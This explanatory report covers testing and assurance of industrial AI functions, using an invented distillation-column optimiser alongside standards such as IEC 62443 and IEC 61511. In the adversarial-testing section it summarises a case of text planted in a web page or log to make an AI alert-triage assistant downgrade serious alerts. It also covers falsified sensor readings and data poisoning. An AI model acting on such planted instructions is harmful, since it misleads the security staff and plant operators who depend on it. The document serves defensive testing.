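# Adversarial testing and operational behaviour validation in the assurance of industrial AI

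## AI functions in industrial plants and the evidence their approval needs

Industrial AI is the use of learned models, software that derives its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by an engineer, in factories, power stations, waterworks and similar sites. These models detect equipment faults, forecast maintenance, recommend operating settings and, at some sites, control equipment directly. Before a plant's owner lets a model influence a physical process, someone has to decide whether it is fit to do so. Much of the evidence for that decision comes from two kinds of test. Operational behaviour validation, or behaviour validation for short, checks whether the AI does its job acceptably under the conditions it will meet in use. Adversarial testing is a search for inputs, data or changes that make the AI behave harmfully. Both differ from cybersecurity testing, which checks whether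 an attacker can access, change or disrupt systems.

The harm a wrong decision can do depends on what the AI can affect. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare a bank with a utility. A failing model at the bank may produce an unnecessary fraud alert, while a failing AI-enabled control system at the utility could cut off power or water. They argue that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to safeguard it.

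### How a plant controls a process

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes. The draft fourth revision of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) includes building automation, transport systems and door access controls in this category, as well as industrial control systems.

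An invented plant with a single distillation column can illustrate the main parts. The column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises, and the component that boils more easily leaves at the top, where a condenser cools it back into liquid. More steam generally gives a sharper separation, up to a point, but it also costs more money. If vapour forms faster than the condenser can cool it, the pressure in the column rises.

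Sensors measure the column's temperatures, flows and pressure. A controller compares a measurement with a setpoint (the target value) and moves an actuator, such as the steam valve, to close the gap. The sensor, controller and actuator together form a control loop. Loops can be nested, with a slower loop supplying the setpoint for a faster one. The 2023 edition of NIST's guide gives cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes. In the invented plant, a controller continually adjusts the steam valve to hold the steam flow at its setpoint, and an operator decides, much less often, what that setpoint should be.

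The operator watches all this and changes setpoints on the same screens. A historian, which is a database of past measurements and settings, keeps the record that engineers consult when something goes wrong and can now use to train models. The safety trip is separate from all of these, because a fault in the control system should not also disable the protection against it. If pressure reaches a fixed high limit, the trip shuts the column down, whatever the controllers and the operator are doing. NIST lists interference with safety systems as a separate type of incident that could endanger human life.

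### Where AI enters the plant

An owner is better described as approving an AI function than a model, because a model by itself has no effect on the plant. An AI function is one task that a learned model performs in the plant, together with its data feeds, software limits, operator display and fallback. The fallback is the conventional or manual control that takes over when somebody switches the function off or rejects its output. The same model with a different sensor feed or looser software limits is therefore a different function, and the old test results may not hold for it.

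*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most authoritative public survey of AI functions in industrial plants. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies come from seven countries. The guidance groups established and potential uses of AI by the levels of the Purdue model, a common scheme that ranks a site's devices and networks from the field equipment up to the business offices.

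| Purdue level | AI uses that CISA lists | Counterpart in the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Mainly a source of data for training models or spotting deviations | Pressure sensor, steam valve |
| 1: local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state | Steam-flow controller |
| 2: local supervision | Early detection of equipment anomalies, with an alert to operators | Operator's screen for the column |
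| 3: site-wide supervision | Maintenance forecasts from historian data; recommendations to operators | Historian |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Language models and agents for workflow; analysis of plant and office data for threats | Production planning office |

Predictive models dominate levels 0 to 3. Large language models usually work at levels 4 and 5, in some cases on data exported from the plant. A model that recommends settings to an operator fits the entry at level 3. The agencies give no example at levels 2 or 3 of a model that changes a process setpoint by itself, and elsewhere in the guidance they advise owners to limit active AI control without a human in the loop. Problems can escalate before operators notice them, which is a safety risk, and delays may prevent an AI system from meeting the strict timing that control requires.

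A function's place in this scheme is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Two models might run on the same server, read data from the same historian and produce the same number, but one might show it on a screen while the other sends it to a controller.

### Authority levels

The authority level of an AI function is what the owner permits it to do. An advisory function shows its output to an operator, who may use or ignore it. A supervised function prepares an action that takes effect only after a human confirms it. An autonomous function acts without human confirmation, within limits.

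*Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?* (2026), a white paper from the cybersecurity testing company Palindrome Technologies, uses much the same ladder but calls the middle rung "supervisory". It bases the amount of oversight on the consequence of a wrong output and the time an operator has to intervene. Periodic review may be enough for low-impact advice. A function of medium consequence may need operator confirmation or threshold limits, and one of high consequence should have a manual override, a fallback, stop conditions and independent validation evidence before it acts alone. A short version by Thermos (2026), written under the same title for the trade site Automation.com, describes autonomy as a staged transfer of authority rather than a feature that an owner enables once the model seems mature.

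Human confirmation is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Operators who have found a system's advice useful tend to stop challenging it, a habit known as automation bias, and Palindrome Technologies warns that supervision can then shrink to approving whatever the model recommends. The risk also depends on how often operators must confirm decisions. An operator who must confirm one every 10 minutes does so 72 times in a 12-hour shift. Evidence for a supervised function therefore has to cover the operator and the display as well as the model. CISA and its partners add that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, which is a problem for any owner whose fallback is manual control.

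Autonomous control of a distillation column already exists in practice. Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, and ENEOS Materials jointly announced that ENEOS Materials would officially adopt an AI controller at a chemical plant, after a field test in which it had controlled a column for almost a year (Yokogawa, 2023). The controller uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from feedback which actions work. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the company had not wanted to replace conventional control where it already worked well. It looked for a process that still needed frequent operator actions, and found one column. These accounts come from a vendor and its customer, though there is no particular reason to doubt the central fact. Almost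 a year of successful control is good evidence about that column under that year's conditions, but it is much weaker evidence about a different plant, and it does not show how the controller would respond to falsified data.

### Verification, validation and assurance

In engineering, verification checks whether a system matches its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need in its intended setting. Assurance is the wider work of assembling enough evidence and argument to justify confidence in a claim about the system.

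Suppose the invented plant installs a software limit on changes to the steam setpoint. A verification test would send the limit an oversized change and check that it blocks the excess. A validation test would check whether the recommendations remain acceptable when, for example, the feed mixture changes or the cooling water is warm. The assurance work would combine these results with the known doubts to determine whether they support a claim such as "this function is fit for advisory use".

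A function can pass verification and fail validation. For example, if the specification does not account for the condenser handling less vapour in hot weather, a model could meet every requirement and still recommend too much steam in August.

### Where the pairing of the two tests comes from

Palindrome Technologies includes both behaviour validation and adversarial testing in a framework of four checkpoints, which it wants suppliers and owners to repeat over a system's life.

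- **Architecture and control verification** examines whether the function has a proper place in the plant's security design, including its data flows, access rights, update routes and supplier connections.
- **Operational behaviour validation** examines whether the function performs its task reliably under representative process conditions, and whether operators can understand its outputs and its uncertainty. The standard to meet rises with the consequence of an error.
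- **Adversarial testing** examines whether manipulated sensor values, stale or corrupted data, unauthorised configuration changes or tampered model files can mislead or degrade the function.
- **Deployment assurance with continuous monitoring** follows the function after installation. It looks for software changes, for growing operator reliance and for drift, a change in the process or its data after which a model performs worse than it did when tested.

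It makes sense to combine behaviour validation with adversarial testing because each covers cases that the other misses. Behaviour validation uses conditions that the plant can expect, but an attacker has no reason to stay within them. Adversarial testing deliberately selects bad cases, so it cannot show how often the function errs in normal operation.

Palindrome Technologies has a commercial interest in the argument. Its white paper repeatedly recommends independent testing, and the company sells laboratory testing, product certification and certification of AI management systems. The paper reports no trial of the framework at a plant and sets no numerical pass mark. It is a reasoned proposal, and it carries more weight if organisations with no commercial interest ask for the same things.

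CISA and its partners ask owners to validate and verify AI performance continuously, test away from production equipment first, log inputs and outputs, and set thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI control. These requests overlap considerably with architecture verification, behaviour validation and monitoring. The agencies say little about adversarial testing. They recommend regular red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, as one item in an example about predictive maintenance. They also ask owners to add adversarial inputs and data poisoning (the corruption of training data) to their threat models, which state what an attacker is assumed to know, reach and want.

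NIST puts more emphasis on attacks, but its work is at an earlier stage. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announce a planned profile, a version of NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework fitted to critical infrastructure. They intend it to support rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification, to emphasise a "heightened need for adversarial robustness" at every stage of a system's life, and to address fail-safe operation. Their examples of trustworthy systems include plant monitors hardened against adversarial input, and optimisers that degrade gracefully in adverse conditions while alerting human supervisors. The note dates from April 2026, and no public draft of the profile seems to have followed by early December.

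So public bodies support the substance of both tests, although neither document adopts the four checkpoints as a scheme or specifies how many bad outputs are too many. In CISA's worked example, a fictional AI system that predicts generator failures, the agencies give figures for the benefits, a 25% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in maintenance costs, but require only that false alarms be "rare". They also observe that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT. For now, an owner who wants a measurable limit on harmful behaviour will have to set one.

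### An invented column optimiser

The owner of the invented plant wants to save steam without spoiling the product. A supplier offers an optimiser, a learned model that reads the column's measurements and recommends a steam setpoint every 10 minutes, or 144 times a day. It starts as an advisory function, in which the recommendation appears on the operator's screen and the operator decides whether to enter it. Later the owner wants the optimiser to write setpoints itself.

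At that point, a software clamp would still limit the size of each setpoint change, and the independent trip would still shut the column down at high pressure. Neither removes the need for testing. The clamp does not limit the total of successive changes, so six permitted increases in an hour could add up to a large one. The trip protects the vessel only by shutting the column down, and an owner who relies on it to catch the optimiser's errors is using up a defence that the plant also needs for other failures.

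For this column, a harmful output is a recommendation that would push pressure past its alarm limit if the plant applied it. The alarm limit lies below the trip pressure, so an output can be harmful without causing a shutdown. A harmful recommendation counts even if an operator ignores it. The measure is therefore the same at every authority level, and the owner can count harmful outputs while the optimiser is still only giving advice.

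Behaviour validation would check the optimiser for harmful outputs across the feeds, equipment states and data faults that the plant can expect. Adversarial testing would check for them under deliberate interference, such as a falsified pressure reading. The results would have different implications for the owner's decisions on advisory use and on autonomy. In advisory use, a harmful recommendation can cause damage only if the operator accepts it and neither the clamp nor the trip stops it. Once the optimiser writes its own setpoints, the operator no longer checks each one, and earlier setpoints affect the measurements used to calculate later ones. A good record in advisory use is therefore relevant to the case for autonomy, but it was obtained while an operator was still controlling the column.

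## How behaviour validation and adversarial testing differ from cybersecurity testing

The owner of the invented column could order a cybersecurity test, a behaviour validation and an adversarial test of the same optimiser and get a different verdict from each. The optimiser could give the operator bad advice over a network that keeps intruders out, or good advice while running on a server that a stranger could alter.

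Palindrome Technologies contrasts conventional OT security testing with AI validation, which examines whether the function stays dependable when its inputs, operating modes or process conditions leave the expected range. This contrast is sound but incomplete. A reading can leave the expected range because a sensor has failed or because someone has deliberately manipulated it, and these causes call for different tests, so the table below has three columns. In the table, a failure criterion is a measurable rule that defines which outputs count as harmful. The owner sets this rule before testing starts.

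| | Cybersecurity testing | Behaviour validation | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to answer | Can an attacker gain access to systems, change them or disrupt them? | Does the function do its job acceptably under the conditions it will meet in use? | Can an attacker with stated knowledge and access make the function behave harmfully? |
| What the testers vary | Accounts, network routes, configurations, attempts to exploit software flaws | Process conditions, equipment states, ordinary data faults | Measurements, training data, model files and settings, chosen to cause harm |
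| What counts as a finding | A usable route to access, change or disruption | Harmful outputs, or too many of them, in conditions that the plant can expect | A harmful output that the assumed attacker could bring about |
| Who has the skills | Penetration testers who know OT, network engineers, control engineers | Process engineers, operators, data scientists | A mixed team of security testers, machine-learning specialists and process engineers |
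| What a clean result does not show | That the outputs are any good, or that false data cannot mislead the function | That the function would withstand a deliberately chosen input, or that nobody can break in | How often the function errs in normal use, or what a different attacker or a longer search would achieve |

Adversarial testing needs the widest mix of skills. A security tester can show that an outsider could falsify a temperature reading, but may not know that the same error is harmless in January and dangerous in August. A process engineer knows this, but may never have considered who can access the sensor.

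### When misbehaviour counts as a successful attack

In a conventional penetration test, authorised testers try to break into a system and prove success with something concrete, such as administrator rights, a copy of restricted data or a stopped service. No such proof exists when an attacker misleads a model through its normal inputs. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes a measure of success meant to cover both kinds of attack. Under its definition, an attacker penetrates an AI-enabled system by feasibly inducing behaviour that is shaped by a learned model and violates an operational objective under a stated threat model.

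In this definition, a feasible path is a sequence of actions, open to the assumed attacker, that affects the system's behaviour. Replacing the optimiser's model file is a feasible path for somebody who controls where the supplier stores it, but not for a visitor with no account. The threat model specifies which attacker the test assumes, so the same experiment can support a finding under one threat model but not under another. The testers must also observe the resulting behaviour. An unlocked cabinet or an unpatched server is a weakness, but it is not a finding until somebody shows what the optimiser recommends as a result.

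Finally, the behaviour has to violate an objective, which Allahbakhsh and colleagues define as an outcome or constraint that the system should preserve in both normal and hostile conditions. Testers can check an objective only if the owner states it specifically, as in "the optimiser never recommends a steam setpoint that would push pressure past the alarm limit" rather than "the optimiser should be reliable".

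An ordinary model error does not meet all of these conditions. For example, the optimiser may recommend too much steam because the plant has started to process a feed mixture that was absent from the training data. The testers can observe this behaviour, and it violates the objective, but no attacker induced it. Noise, thin training data and poor calibration can produce similar errors. These errors all matter to the owner, and behaviour validation is meant to find them, but they are evidence of penetration only if the assumed attacker could cause them, for instance by controlling what goes into the feed tank.

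The same paper sorts test results into five outcomes. For the column, they would look like this:

- **Confirmed penetration:** a false reading that the assumed attacker could produce leads, repeatedly, to harmful recommendations.
- **Conditional penetration:** the false reading has this effect only in some circumstances, such as when the cooling water is warm.
- **Behavioural susceptibility:** the false reading shifts the recommendation, but pressure would stay below the alarm limit.
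- **Non-security model failure:** the optimiser makes a harmful recommendation, and the testers find no feasible way for an attacker to cause it.
- **No observed penetration:** nothing that the testers tried worked under the stated assumptions, which is not proof of security in general.

How a result is classified depends on how the owner words the objective. If the objective is to keep column pressure below the alarm limit, a harmful recommendation that the operator rejects does not violate it, and the result may drop from penetration to susceptibility. The same event is a penetration if the objective is that the optimiser makes no such recommendation, which is the stricter wording the owner of the invented plant already uses. Allahbakhsh and colleagues allow either wording. They grade severity separately, according to the system's authority, the process it affects and the other controls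 in place.

Their worked example is an assistant that sorts alerts for an office security team. The attacker has no account on the team's systems but can plant text in a web page or log entry that the assistant will later read. The testers first run a known alert without the planted text to confirm that the assistant treats it as serious. They then add the text and run the alert many times, recording how often the assistant downgrades it.

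Tests on the column also need a baseline run, because without one nobody could tell whether the interference caused a harmful recommendation or the optimiser would have made it anyway. Repetition needs some adjustment, because a language model may answer the same input differently each time, whereas an optimiser may well return the same number. In that case the testers would learn more by repeating the interference across different feeds and weather than by running one identical trial a hundred times. The office example is hypothetical, so the case for the definition rests on argument rather than experiments.

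### Four cases on the column optimiser

In the following invented cases, the optimiser is advisory. One of its inputs is the temperature of the cooling water, which affects how much vapour the condenser can condense.

When a system is both secure and well behaved, the security testers find no usable way in. The process engineers see no harmful outputs in the conditions they chose, and a search with falsified readings produces none either. The tests have no fault to find, but their clean results apply only to the routes, conditions and attacker that the testers considered.

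In this example, the network is secure, but at nine in the morning the data link from the cooling-water thermometer freezes, and the historian keeps recording 18°C. By mid-afternoon the water has reached 27°C, but the optimiser still receives 18°C and recommends a steam flow that the condenser could have handled in the morning but cannot handle now. Behaviour validation finds this fault if the test plan includes frozen readings. A cybersecurity test is unlikely to find it, because every account, device and message is legitimate. In Allahbakhsh and colleagues' terms, this is a non-security model failure.

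Suppose security testers use a forgotten supplier account to reach the optimiser's server and find that they could replace the model file, but leave it unchanged. The next day's 144 recommendations are unaffected, so behaviour validation cannot reveal the fault that the cybersecurity test found. An adversarial test could start from this access and measure what a tampered model would do to the column, but only if somebody already knows about the access or assumes it in the threat model.

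This case also exposes a problem with the definition. Allahbakhsh and colleagues present conventional penetration as a special case of penetration as they define it. But a break-in that alters no behaviour violates no objective about steam or pressure, so it would not count under a literal reading of their definition. The owner could fix this by adding an objective such as "only authorised staff can change the model". It seems simpler to keep the conventional measure of success alongside the new one, particularly as they insist that conventional testing remains necessary.

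An attacker can mislead an industrial AI system without breaking into any plant system. In one threat model, a contractor has no account on any plant system but can reach the cooling-water thermometer in the yard and make it read low. The testers use a simulator because a trial on the running column could cause the harm they are looking for. When they lower the reading by nine degrees on a simulated hot afternoon, the optimiser recommends too much steam. Adversarial testing finds this fault, but a cybersecurity test confined to networks and accounts would miss it. A broader cybersecurity test might list the thermometer as physically exposed without establishing how a false reading affects the recommendations.

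The optimiser makes the same recommendation whether the 18°C reading comes from the frozen link or the contractor's thermometer, but the owner should weigh the two cases differently. Links freeze at some rate, which the owner may be able to estimate from maintenance records, and only a few of those failures will coincide with hot weather and heavy production. The contractor can wait for a day with both, so a fault that is too rare to worry about as an accident may be serious as an attack. The two cases also need different remedies, because a check for readings that never change would catch the frozen link but miss a thermometer whose readings rise and fall normally but are always nine degrees low.

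### What existing standards and engineering practice cover

An experienced control engineer could object that plants already have security standards, and that engineers have long checked how a control scheme responds to a bad sensor. On this view, an owner who applies both properly doesn't need a separate adversarial test.

The main security standard here is IEC 62443, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) series on industrial control systems. Part 3-2, *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), requires dividing a system into zones and conduits, assessing the risk to each, giving each a target security level and documenting the resulting security requirements. IEC describes a zone as a group of assets formed on the basis of risk, and conduits as the communications between zones.

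In the invented plant, the historian and the optimiser's server might form one zone, the steam-flow controller and the operator's screen another, and the safety trip a third. The conduit between the optimiser's zone and the control zone carries a number for display while the optimiser is advisory, but carries commands once the optimiser writes its own setpoints. The owner would then have good reason to reassess the conduit's risk. The owner can therefore use the standard to take account of a change in authority level, at least for security.

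The series has four security levels. Schneider Electric's product documentation, *IEC 62443 Standard*, describes them by the attacker each should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, and level 2 covers an isolated hacker with generic skills, simple means and low motivation. LMU's university lecture notes, *OT Security Notes* (2026), distinguish the target level, which comes from the risk assessment, from the level a product is capable of and the level the installed system achieves. If the optimiser's zone has a target of 3 but achieves only 2, the owner needs to close the gap through upgrades or compensating controls. Setting a target level is useful preparation for adversarial testing because the owner has to decide how capable an attacker to plan for.

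The best support for the objection is in the documentation for PLCnext, an industrial control platform. It describes a security level as the degree of confidence that a system "is free of security vulnerabilities and operates in the intended manner". An optimiser that recommends dangerous amounts of steam is not operating in the intended manner, so the standard might seem to cover it already.

The detailed requirements are narrower than that description. IEC links its technical requirements for control systems to seven foundational ones: identification and authentication, control over use, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events and the availability of resources. A plant could do well on all seven even if the thermometer in the yard reads nine degrees low, because the false reading comes from the right device and arrives unaltered. Under the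 standard, an owner can still list a false measurement as a threat in the risk assessment. But the seven requirements don't specify how good a steam recommendation has to be, or how many harmful ones are acceptable.

NIST's OT security guide (SP 800-82) gives guidance on similar topics. The 2023 edition covers risk management, network architecture, remote access, anomaly detection, incident response and recovery. It also includes sets of security controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact OT systems. According to Industrial Cyber's *New NIST SP 800-82r3 document published focusing on expansion in scope*, the intended readers include control engineers and penetration-testing consultants, so two of the professions that adversarial testing needs already share a security reference.

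The guide is now under revision. In January, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed adding or expanding guidance on several technologies in OT, including AI, machine learning, behavioural anomaly detection and digital twins (simulated counterparts of real equipment). NIST released the draft fourth revision on 21 September. Its announcement listed a reorganisation around NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, more guidance on asset management and network monitoring, and advice on zero trust, an approach in which systems check each request instead of trusting anything already inside the network. The list does not mention AI, but it is short, and the draft may still cover it. Comments closed on 30 November, and the 2023 edition is still the current final version.

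NIST is also working on AI-related security risks in a separate document, the Cyber AI Profile. National Law Review reported the release of a preliminary draft in December 2025. The profile covers the cybersecurity risks and opportunities that AI introduces, not whether a particular optimiser gives good advice.

A plant that followed IEC 62443 and SP 800-82 carefully would have a good chance of finding the forgotten supplier account, but it would still need process engineers to discover that the optimiser mishandles a frozen thermometer reading. This example alone shows that meeting security standards does not ensure safe behaviour. Palindrome Technologies, which recommends placing AI components within the structure of IEC 62443, similarly argues that a platform can satisfy the relevant controls and still produce unsafe recommendations when a model drifts or the plant leaves the conditions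 that engineers validated.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues find a similar gap in more general guidance. They argue that SP 800-115, NIST's guide to technical security testing, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques real attackers use, help testers plan and run a test but do not define success when only the AI's behaviour has changed. Their comparison does not include IEC 62443 or SP 800-82, so it cannot settle the objection for industrial plants by itself.

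Ordinary engineering validation covers the frozen link. Control engineers check what happens when a sensor reads too high, reads too low or stops updating. A learned model needs the same checks, and probably more of them, because nobody can read through its rules to see where its behaviour changes. But engineering validation tends to leave out intent. Engineers usually weigh a fault by its likelihood and often treat separate faults as independent. They would consider it very unlikely that two thermometers drift by the same amount, in the same direction, on the hottest day of the year. An attacker who can reach both thermometers can make this happen, and a cross-check between them would not detect it.

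Adversarial testing combines elements of security testing and engineering validation. Security supplies the threat model and the requirement that an attack path be feasible. Engineering validation supplies the failure criterion and the knowledge of which outputs would harm the process. In *Cybersecurity Testing for Industry 4.0*, Ndiaye, Kirdan and Waedt (2024) attacked a fault detector for a simulated water treatment and distribution system by gradually poisoning its data, and measured the effect on the detector's robustness and performance. They present the work as security testing in the context of IEC 62443, but also use the attack to highlight the importance of verification and validation. This is a proof of concept on a simulator, but it shows that one experiment can serve both purposes.

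The boundary between behaviour validation and adversarial testing is less clear in practice. Palindrome Technologies includes communication disruptions and changes in load or product mix among its conditions for adversarial testing, and none of these requires an attacker. Under the definition by Allahbakhsh and colleagues, a failure in those conditions would belong to behaviour validation unless the testers could show how an attacker might cause it. Who is responsible for a test matters more than what it is called. If the security team regards bad recommendations as a quality problem, and the process engineers regard falsified readings as a security problem, nobody will test the thermometer in the yard. The owner has to assign that test to a named person.

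## Setting the operating limits, failure criteria and attacker assumptions before testing

Anyone testing the thermometer in the yard needs to know how warm the cooling water may get while the optimiser is running, what pressure counts as harmful, and what the contractor could plausibly do. If the owner leaves these questions to the tester, the tester will tend to choose answers that suit the easiest test. The owner should settle them in writing before testing, starting with what the plant will rely on the optimiser for, then the operating envelope, the hazard analysis, the failure criteria, the threat model and a record that links each hazard to a test. All the figures for the column are invented.

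### What the plant will rely on

For the optimiser, it is enough to state that the plant relies on it to save steam but not to keep pressure below any limit. The steam-flow controller, the operator and the trip limit the pressure.

This statement determines what the owner has to prove. For a function that the plant relies on only for savings, the owner has to show that it does not add danger, since an optimiser that does nothing useful only wastes money. If the plant relies on a function to prevent an accident, the owner has to show that it will work when needed, at a stated rate, including under rare adverse conditions. Reliance can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. A plant that installs an AI fault detector and later cancels the weekly pump inspection now relies on the detector, even if nobody has recorded the change.

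Engineers already have a scale for this kind of reliance, the safety integrity level (SIL). They use it to grade protective functions such as the column's trip under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industries. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed once a year or less | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously |
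|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Suppose the column's trip fails on one demand in 20, which puts it in SIL 1. If something drives the pressure to the trip limit once in 10 years, the trip will fail to keep the pressure within the limit about once in 200 years. If the optimiser's mistakes raise the demands to one a year, that will happen about once in 20 years, even though the trip is no more likely to fail on each demand.

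The optimiser therefore matters to safety even though nobody relies on it for safety. In its guidance *Control systems*, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) asks major-hazard sites to design ordinary control systems so that their failures do not place more demands on the protective system than its designers anticipated.

### Why the optimiser should earn no safety credit

IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction that a plant may claim even for conventional control. This matters if a supplier argues that a good optimiser makes the column safer and that the owner should count this in the risk calculation. Ed Marszal, who has contributed to the US committee on the standard since 1994, explains the clauses in a podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis. A plant may claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for its ordinary control system as a layer of protection. When a control failure starts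 the event, the plant may not assume that such failures occur less often than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years. Most companies round this to once in 10 years.

Marszal concedes that the second figure, 10⁻⁵ per hour, is pessimistic, because it implies 10 dangerous failures a year in a plant with 100 control loops. But SIL 1 begins at that rate, so anyone who claims a better one has to design, test and maintain the controller as safety-critical. HSE applies the same limit.

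The factor of 10 is the maximum credit, and a function gets it only under certain conditions. In Marszal's example, a fired heater uses a flame to heat liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the ordinary control system turns the flame down to a minimum, which protects the tubes and avoids a costly restart, with a separate shutdown as backup. The turn-down function has a defined trigger and action, but to get the credit, the plant must also document it, test it, protect it against tampering, and keep it independent of both the initiating event and the other layers.

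The optimiser would struggle to meet these conditions. It has no defined protective action, and it reads the same instruments as the rest of the control system, so one bad sensor could both cause a problem and stop the optimiser from detecting it. Most importantly, its own mistakes can start the event. Marszal advises against crediting a control loop as protection when its failure is the initiating event. A worked table from the control-system maker ABB shows the effect of this for a fire after a distillation column ruptures. Before the safety instrumented function acts, the expected frequency is 10⁻⁷ a year when the cause is a loss of cooling water, but 10⁻⁶ when the cause is a failed steam control loop, because the steam loop case is credited with a factor of 10 less protection.

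The optimiser may still reduce demands on the trip, for example by cutting steam before a hot afternoon, and the owner can benefit from this without claiming credit for it. The owner might claim some credit for a different AI function, such as an alert about a failing pump, if the alert shares no equipment with the cause of the event and the operator has time to act. Even then, HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in 10, so the owner could hardly claim more than a factor of 10 for the alert and the operator together.

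### Writing the operating envelope

The operating envelope is the stated range of process conditions, equipment states and data quality within which the plant may use the function. For the column it might read:

- **Process conditions:** feed between 8 and 12 tonnes an hour, with 35% to 50% of the lighter component, and cooling water between 6°C and 28°C.
- **Equipment states:** both cooling-water pumps running, and the steam-flow controller in automatic.
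- **Data quality:** every reading less than two minutes old, and no temperature exactly constant for more than 30 minutes.
- **Excluded modes:** start-up, shutdown, maintenance, process upsets and emergency shutdown.

The excluded modes come from the hazard analysis that IEC 61511 already requires, which, as Kenexis explains, has to consider each of them as well as normal operation. It makes sense to exclude start-up for a learned model because temperatures and flows change quickly, and the column may start up only a few times a year, so the training data will contain few examples. HSE expects a plant's control system to remain stable during start-up and shutdown, so the fallback has to cover any mode that the optimiser does not.

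The optimiser can keep running in a mode that the operating limits exclude, so each limit needs a measurement that shows when the column has crossed it, and an action that follows, such as withdrawing the recommendation and telling the operator. The measurement may itself be wrong. For example, if the thermometer in the yard reads nine degrees low, water at 32°C appears as 23°C and the column seems to be well within its limits. To detect this error, the owner would need a second, independent measurement, or a check that compares the heat leaving the condenser with the heat going in.

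*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) uses "operating envelope" slightly differently, to mean the set of actions an AI agent may take and the conditions under which it must pass a decision to a human. The framework is a proposal illustrated with a fictional bank, but its advice that something other than the AI should enforce important prohibitions where feasible suits a plant well. In the invented plant, ordinary control code that an engineer can read should therefore withdraw the optimiser when it is outside its envelope.

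The owner should base the envelope on the conditions the plant needs rather than copy it from the training data. Suppose the plant needs to run with cooling water at up to 28°C, but the supplier trained the optimiser on records from October to May, when the water never exceeded 21°C. An envelope copied from those records would stop at 21°C. The plant would then have to switch the optimiser off for most of the summer or, more likely, someone would leave it running in untested conditions. If the owner starts from the plant's needs, they can see the gap between 21°C and 28°C and ask for more data, test that range hard or exclude it deliberately.

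Ranges copied from the records can also be too wide. The records may include one day with the highest feed rate and another with the warmest water, but no day with both. The two together would then fall within the ranges even though the model was never trained on that combination, which is the dangerous one for this column. The records may also contain a few hours of start-up, which would widen every range to cover a mode the owner wanted to exclude.

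### From hazard analysis to a harmful output

The list of harmful outputs should come from a hazard analysis, because testers who write their own list tend to include the failures they already know how to produce.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant section by section and combines guide words such as "more", "less", "no" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. For "more pressure" in the column, the team would ask what could cause it, what would happen next and what safeguards exist. Possible causes include loss of cooling water, a blocked vapour line and too much steam.

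System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, focuses on control decisions instead of equipment deviations. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then maps who or what controls what, and considers four ways each control action could be unsafe: not giving it when needed, giving it when it is dangerous, giving it too early or too late, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. STPA suits AI functions because their decisions can be dangerous even when no component has broken.

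For the column, the loss is an injury or a release of hot flammable vapour, and the hazard is pressure above the alarm limit. The relevant control action is the steam setpoint, which the optimiser recommends and the operator enters. One unsafe control action is:

*The optimiser recommends a higher steam setpoint when the condenser cannot condense the extra vapour.*

The team next asks why this might happen. The cooling-water reading might be frozen or false. Deposits inside the condenser might have reduced its capacity, which the optimiser cannot measure directly. The feed might contain more of the lighter component than any feed in the training data, or somebody might have replaced the model. The team uses the rest of the method to find other unsafe actions, such as the optimiser leaving the setpoint unchanged as the water warms. A team that considered only excessive recommendations could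 miss that one.

The two methods complement each other, and the owner probably already has a HAZOP for the column. HSE's *Distillation columns* lists 13 failure modes that can be used as a further check, including corrosion, impact, impurities, overheating, overpressurisation and human error. The optimiser could contribute to overheating and overpressurisation, but it cannot cause a vehicle impact. It could also contribute to human error by making a bad recommendation that an operator accepts.

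### Turning hazards into failure criteria

"Too much steam" is not something a tester can count. A failure criterion needs a quantity, a limit, a time and a way to decide. The invented column normally runs at 1.5 bar, with an alarm at 1.8 bar and a trip at 2.1 bar. Its criterion could be:

*A recommendation is harmful if applying that setpoint, without the clamp and under the true process conditions, would take column pressure above 1.8 bar within 60 minutes.*

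The word "true" is essential because the recommendation will look harmless if the tester calculates the resulting pressure from the same false 18°C reading the optimiser used. Judging the setpoint itself, rather than the size of each change, also catches the series of small increases that the clamp allows.

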